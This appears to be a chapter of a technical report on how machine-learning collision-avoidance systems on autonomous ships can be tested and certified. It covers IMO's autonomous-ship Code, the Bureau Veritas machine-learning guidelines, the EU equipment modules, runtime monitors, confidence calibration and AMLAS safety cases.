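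IMO recommends model tests or simulations before a ship's full-scale test but does not accept simulation as a replacement for it. This is sensible for a camera network, given the weaknesses of simulated pictures. A ship can also start operating under a provisional certificate while its tests continue, if its individual systems have already passed theirs. The flag state limits the period and the area, and the ship should have extra protection during the tests. IACS (2026) reports that the group that drafted the Code proposed interim certification and data logging to support early operations and accident investigations.

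### The trial phase

IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary Code before making it mandatory. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee agreed to this "experience-building phase" in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. The committee left that discussion to its next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) schedules for mid-December. Ships therefore have no agreed form for reporting their experience as of early December 2026.

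IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting the mandatory code, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) adds that IMO can adopt the code before the trial phase is complete. Governments could therefore settle the binding rules before they have much evidence about how trained networks fail at sea.

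The quality of that evidence will depend on what ships record. IMO wants ships to keep logs for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Uncompressed video from the bearing sensor would take up almost 590 terabytes in that time, so a supplier might prefer to store only the boxes and bearings. But the network draws no box around a ship it misses, so investigators could not find that ship in the log. The reporting form should therefore require at least some compressed video, or radar tracks to compare with the boxes.

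### Human oversight

Every ship under the Code needs a human master who can intervene, though the master need not be on board. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, questions whether any function can be fully autonomous under this requirement. Friedman analysed an advanced draft, but the adopted text still defines autonomous processes as working without human intervention and expects people to be ready to take over.

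This apparent contradiction is useful for a network that nobody can fully verify, because a person can correct some of its mistakes. But the protection is limited, because an operator needs a reason to intervene and a missed ship produces no warning. In the simulated crossing described earlier, the craft had to turn within 64 seconds of the other ship's turn. A remote operator who relied on the same camera display might be unaware of the problem for most of that time. The operator therefore needs information that is independent of the network, even if the override controls already are.

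### Bureau Veritas on machine learning

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is much more specific about networks. It divides the work between a provider, who develops the system, and a deployer, who adapts and operates it. Together they submit 18 sets of documents covering the intended use, risks, data, model, complete system and operation. The guidelines are a guidance note, with recommendations rather than binding class rules.

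The provider must describe the architecture and explain why it suits the task, but the required tests do not depend on the architecture. A worked example uses convolutional networks, while LSTMs are mentioned only as an example of a time-series method. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, has additional requirements, but networks with memory have none, so an auditor who followed the list exactly could approve the track predictor without asking when its memory resets.

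The provider evaluates each model on eight dimensions: performance, robustness, reproducibility, confidence, security, complexity, explainability and interpretability. For each, the provider chooses at least one measure, justifies it and sets an acceptable score. The worked example is a convolutional network that detects ships and obstacles:

| Measure | Acceptable score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 0.90 | 0.905 on test data |
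| Overlap between predicted and true boxes | Mean of at least 0.75 | Mean 0.77, lowest 0.69 |
| Accuracy after an adversarial change to the image | At least 0.85 | Mean 0.88, lowest 0.83 |
| Accuracy on images unlike the training data | At least 0.80 | Mean 0.82, lowest 0.76 |

These figures are illustrations, and suppliers shouldn't copy them as pass marks. An accuracy of 0.905 means almost one answer in ten is wrong. The example also omits the number of test images. With 1,000 independent images, the 95% lower limit on the true accuracy would be about 0.89, which is below the acceptable score of 0.90. It would take about 9,300 images to show that the true accuracy of a network with this result exceeds 0.90.

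The robustness result is even harder to interpret because the example doesn't say how much the images were changed. It used the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a quick attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that most increases the error. A network that withstands a change of one brightness step may fail at eight. The lowest scores for both adversarial and unfamiliar images are also below the stated limits, but the example still treats the averages as a pass. If the lowest score came from ships seen against a low sun, the average would hide a weakness that an auditor needs to find.

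After the provider's evaluation, the deployer validates the whole machine-learning system on real-world data. This includes trials under the expected conditions, tests inside and outside the ODD, and checks that operators can stop or override the system. Bureau Veritas accepts statistical, formal, empirical and simulation methods, alone or in combination, so mathematical proof is optional. It does not ask for neuron coverage, which is reasonable because that metric reveals little about a network's faults.

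The guidance excludes the integration of a machine-learning system into a larger one. IMO's approval process covers the ship as a whole, so the two documents complement each other, but there can still be faults that neither covers. In the simulated crossing, for example, somebody would have to be responsible for testing the camera network, the LSTM and the planner together.

DNV makes a similar division between two recommended practices, DNV-RP-0665 for machine-learning applications and DNV-RP-0671 for the larger systems that contain AI. Its class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships identify the function concerned and how far it operates without people. A notation for autonomous navigation applies to the ship's function, so it should not count as proof that a particular camera network works on other vessels. ABS has its own requirements for autonomous and remote-control functions.

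### Approval after retraining

Test results no longer apply once a developer retrains a network, but the rules on when retraining requires a new approval are fairly loose.

IMO calls for an additional survey after major software changes, including updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. It is unclear whether retraining a ship detector would count if the detector keeps the same connections and never crashes, but misses different ships. If the change also alters the assumptions behind the ship's concept of operations, the developer has to repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment.

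Bureau Veritas requires a new approval when a change affects the system's operational context, meaning its tasks, limits and operating conditions. Retraining the bearing sensor for use at night would require one. Retraining it to find more cargo ships in daylight might not, but the developers would still have to document the update, evaluate the new model and validate the system again. The VerifAI audit is stricter, because a software update can lead to a re-audit even when the product's purpose stays the same. Any retraining should be followed by at least a test on new images, including images from conditions in which the old version worked well.

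### The EU route and module K

Equipment that international conventions require on ships registered in the European Union has to comply with the Marine Equipment Directive. A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has appointed, examines it under one or more modules:

| Module | What the notified body examines |
|---|---|
| B | The design, and usually a specimen of the product |
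| D | The manufacturer's quality system for production |
| E | The manufacturer's quality system for final inspection and testing |
| F | Finished products, to check that they match the approved type |
| G | A single unit, without a separate type approval |

A manufacturer either combines module B with module D, E or F, or uses module G alone. Koch and colleagues concluded in VerifAI that none of these modules fits a trained network.

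The production modules add little, because every copy of a frozen network is identical and a computer can confirm this by comparing the files. The hard part is checking whether the original works, which falls under module B, the type examination. That examination needs a standard to test against, and IMO has none for cameras that recognise ships. It also approves a fixed type, while a developer may want to retrain the network several times a year.

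Koch and colleagues therefore proposed an additional module, K, for products with AI. It could contain steps like those in their ten-step audit. Module K would give notified bodies a procedure, but it would not specify how many ships a camera may miss. That figure would still have to come from a performance standard or the manufacturer's own claim, such as the 95% claimed for the bearing sensor.

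The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap directly, because it leaves the detailed rules for marine equipment to the Directive. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems include risk management, good data, technical documentation and human oversight. The European Commission must take these requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements, but this makes little immediate difference to manufacturers of marine equipment because most of those requirements don't apply to them directly.

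A voluntary camera aid may fall outside even the Directive, since no convention requires ships to carry one. The bearing sensor could then go on sale without a notified body examining it. A shipowner who wanted independent evidence would have to request it from the manufacturer or a classification society.

### Three classes of AI technology

If nobody can fully verify a network, designers can still build a system that does not depend on it entirely. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety functions, helps them decide how much extra protection is necessary. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

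| Class | Can developers show that it is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, with existing safety standards |
| 2 | Not with existing standards alone, but they can identify additional methods that close the gap |
| 3 | No, because nobody can identify a sufficient set of methods |

Barker and colleagues apply this to collision avoidance. A frozen camera network backed by radar falls in Class 2. Because the network is frozen, test results remain valid for the version on board. The radar can detect ships that the camera misses. The developers still need evidence for both. If the network kept learning in service and had no backup, Class 2 would be much harder to justify, because the tested version would soon differ from the one in use.

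The same reasoning applies to the track predictor. Its developers could freeze it, reset its memory before each set of reports, and compare its predictions with those of a constant-velocity filter. Its architecture affects which tests they need but does not determine its class.

Whether the additional methods close the gap is a matter of judgement. Radar, for example, may miss many of the same vessels as the camera, because small, low craft are difficult for both sensors to detect. A developer who claims Class 2 should therefore test the camera and radar on the same encounters and count the vessels that both miss.

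### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor can trigger a fallback when a network's output seems unreliable. The simplest monitors check the inputs. A program can switch off the bearing sensor when measured roll exceeds 5 degrees. For the track predictor, a program can count the seconds since the last AIS report. Engineers can verify such rules with conventional methods, because each has a written limit and a known correct result.

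A monitor can also check whether an output is physically possible. If the LSTM predicts that a cargo ship will be 900 metres from its present position in one minute, the ship would have to travel at 29 knots. The monitor could reject this prediction if the ship cannot exceed 20 knots. It would not catch a prediction that is possible but wrong, such as a straight course for a ship that has started to turn.

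Comparing each prediction with the next observed position can catch some of these errors. In the simulated crossing, the first observed position after the camera gap came 30 seconds after the other ship's turn. It was 96 metres from where the ship would have been on its old course. A monitor with a 50-metre threshold would have rejected the LSTM's track at once. One more position, ten seconds later, would have allowed a simple estimate of the new course. The craft could then have turned after about 40 seconds instead of 90, within the 64-second limit.

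However, a camera's distance estimates can be wrong by tens of metres, so a 50-metre limit might reject many good predictions. The monitor needs its own tests for missed failures and false alarms. Suppose a network fails in 200 of 10,000 encounters, and the monitor detects 90% of the failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other encounters. It would catch 180 failures, miss 20 and raise 490 false alarms. Only about one alarm in four would be genuine, and a crew might soon start to ignore the monitor.

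Verifying the 90% figure takes many encounters, because the monitor's detection rate can be measured only when the network fails. To be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 90% of failures, a tester needs to see it catch 29 independent failures without missing any. At a failure rate of 2%, that takes about 1,450 encounters. Deliberately degrading the inputs would produce failures faster, but these may be easier to detect than the failures that happen at sea.

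Bureau Veritas wants automatic safeguards to respond when the input data are poor or missing, the system leaves its intended domain, or its scores fall outside agreed limits. The society decides whether to accept these limits, and gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example of one it might consider insufficient.

An operating log in the guidance records an error rate of 0.064 during an hour of heavy rain, below the limit of 0.08. In service, a computer can't calculate an error rate from the network's output alone, because the calculation also requires the correct answers. These must come from another source, such as radar, AIS or a person who checks the pictures later. Each source misses different things; for example, a monitor that compares the camera only with AIS will not detect that the network has missed a fishing boat with no transmitter.

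The fallback needs testing as well. Switching off the bearing sensor may be safe on a bridge with an alert officer and a working radar, but it could be dangerous on a craft that has no other way to detect ships, especially if the monitor triggers the fallback during an encounter. IMO expects developers to define fallback states in advance and make them testable. For such a craft, the fallback might be to slow down and call a remote operator, but slowing down can surprise the crew of a ship behind.

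### When a network is confident and wrong

Many networks output a confidence score, and it is tempting to trigger the fallback whenever this score is low. A common formula converts the network's internal score s into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If the score s is 3, the confidence is 95%, and if s is 5, it is 99.3%. But s is only a weighted sum that measures how strongly the picture matches what the network has learned. If a detector has learned to rely on wakes, a long white wave crest may produce a score of 5, and therefore 99.3% confidence, even though no ship is there.

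Developers can check the network's confidence scores against labelled images. Among 1,000 detections with a confidence of about 95%, about 950 should be correct. If only 880 are, the network is overconfident, and the developers can adjust the formula for the score so that it gives 88% instead. This adjustment, called calibration, is valid only for images similar to those used in the check. Scores calibrated on images taken in clear weather may still be far too high in glare.

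Low confidence is a particularly poor warning of missed ships. If the network draws no box around a ship, there may be no score to check, and the boxes it does draw can all have high confidence. The log in the Bureau Veritas guidance has an average confidence of 82% against a limit of 80%, but this average does not measure how many ships the system missed.

Another approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This can expose mistakes specific to one training run but, as with DeepXplore, not those that all the networks share. For the track predictor, several networks could reasonably agree that a ship will continue straight because its turn has not yet affected the reports, and all be wrong two minutes later.

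Uncertainty estimates are better used to increase caution than to reduce it. The planner can keep a larger distance from the other ship when the estimate is high, but it should still keep the normal safety margin and continue to compare the network's output with data from other sensors when the estimate is low.

### Explanation methods in fault trees

In a fault tree for the bearing sensor, the branch for the network normally stops at "AI error". Jungbauer proposes using explanation methods to make this branch more specific. These methods estimate which parts of an input most influenced a network's answer, and in a picture they often mark the influential pixels in colour.

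If these pictures repeatedly highlight the water behind a ship instead of its hull, the engineers could replace part of "AI error" with two conditions joined by AND: the network relies on the wake, and the ship has no visible wake. They could test whether the network relies on the wake by covering it in some input images and measuring how many detections disappear.

The new branch can also help to predict failures in different waters. Suppose the sensor misses 20% of ships without a wake and 3% of the others. If one ship in ten has no wake, the overall miss rate is:

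0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3% = 4.7%

The sensor meets its claimed recognition rate of 95% of ships. But if six in ten ships near an anchorage had no wake, it would miss 13.2% of the ships there, far more than the 5% the claim allows. A fault tree with a single 4.7% figure for "AI error" would not show this increase.

The proposal depends on the explanation being correct. Different methods can highlight different pixels for the same answer, and a coloured patch over the water does not show whether the network responded to foam, texture or brightness. Engineers should therefore treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it on altered or newly collected images. A miss is also harder to explain than a detection, because there is no box whose causes they can trace.

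Engineers also can't know when they have found every cause, so the fault tree will still need a branch for unexplained network errors, with a probability based on tests. Jungbauer's proposal can shrink that branch by tracing some of these errors to specific hazards that developers can fix, but it doesn't make the network equivalent to conventional software.

### Joining the evidence with AMLAS

A supplier may end up with test results, a few proofs, simulated encounters and a runtime monitor, none of which is enough by itself. AMLAS, the method from Paterson and colleagues, organises such material into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each claim in the argument needs evidence. The method has six stages, which could look like this for the bearing sensor:

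| Stage | Example of a claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The ship needs a bearing before another vessel is within one nautical mile | Hazard analysis and time needed to turn |
| Requirements | The miss rate stays below a set limit at every viewing angle | Calculations from simulated encounters |
| Data | The images represent the ODD | Counts for each angle, distance and level of light |
| Learning | The chosen network and training method suit the task | Comparisons with other networks |
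| Verification | The network meets its requirements on new images | Independent tests, and proofs for limited changes |
| Deployment | The network works safely on board | Sea trials, and tests of the monitor and fallback |

The order of the stages makes missing evidence easier to see. A test score of 97% is evidence for the verification stage, but it is relevant only if the requirements specify the right ships and the data include them. If the images contain no ships at anchor, more testing on the same images won't show whether the network can recognize them. A proof that the network tolerates small pixel changes also doesn't support a claim that it works in rain.

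The method applies to any architecture, but the claims can address the risks of a particular one. For the track predictor, the requirements could limit the effect of a false report, and the deployment evidence could show that the program resets the LSTM's memory between ships. An auditor would then see the LSTM's special risks even though neither IMO nor Bureau Veritas has a separate test for them.

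AMLAS does not determine how low the miss rate has to be or how much evidence is enough. The developer also writes the argument and has an interest in selecting favourable results. An independent reviewer should therefore start with the claim that would do the most harm if it were false and look for evidence against it. For the bearing sensor, the reviewer could collect new pictures of anchored ships seen bow-on against a low sun and check whether the radar finds the ships that the camera misses.
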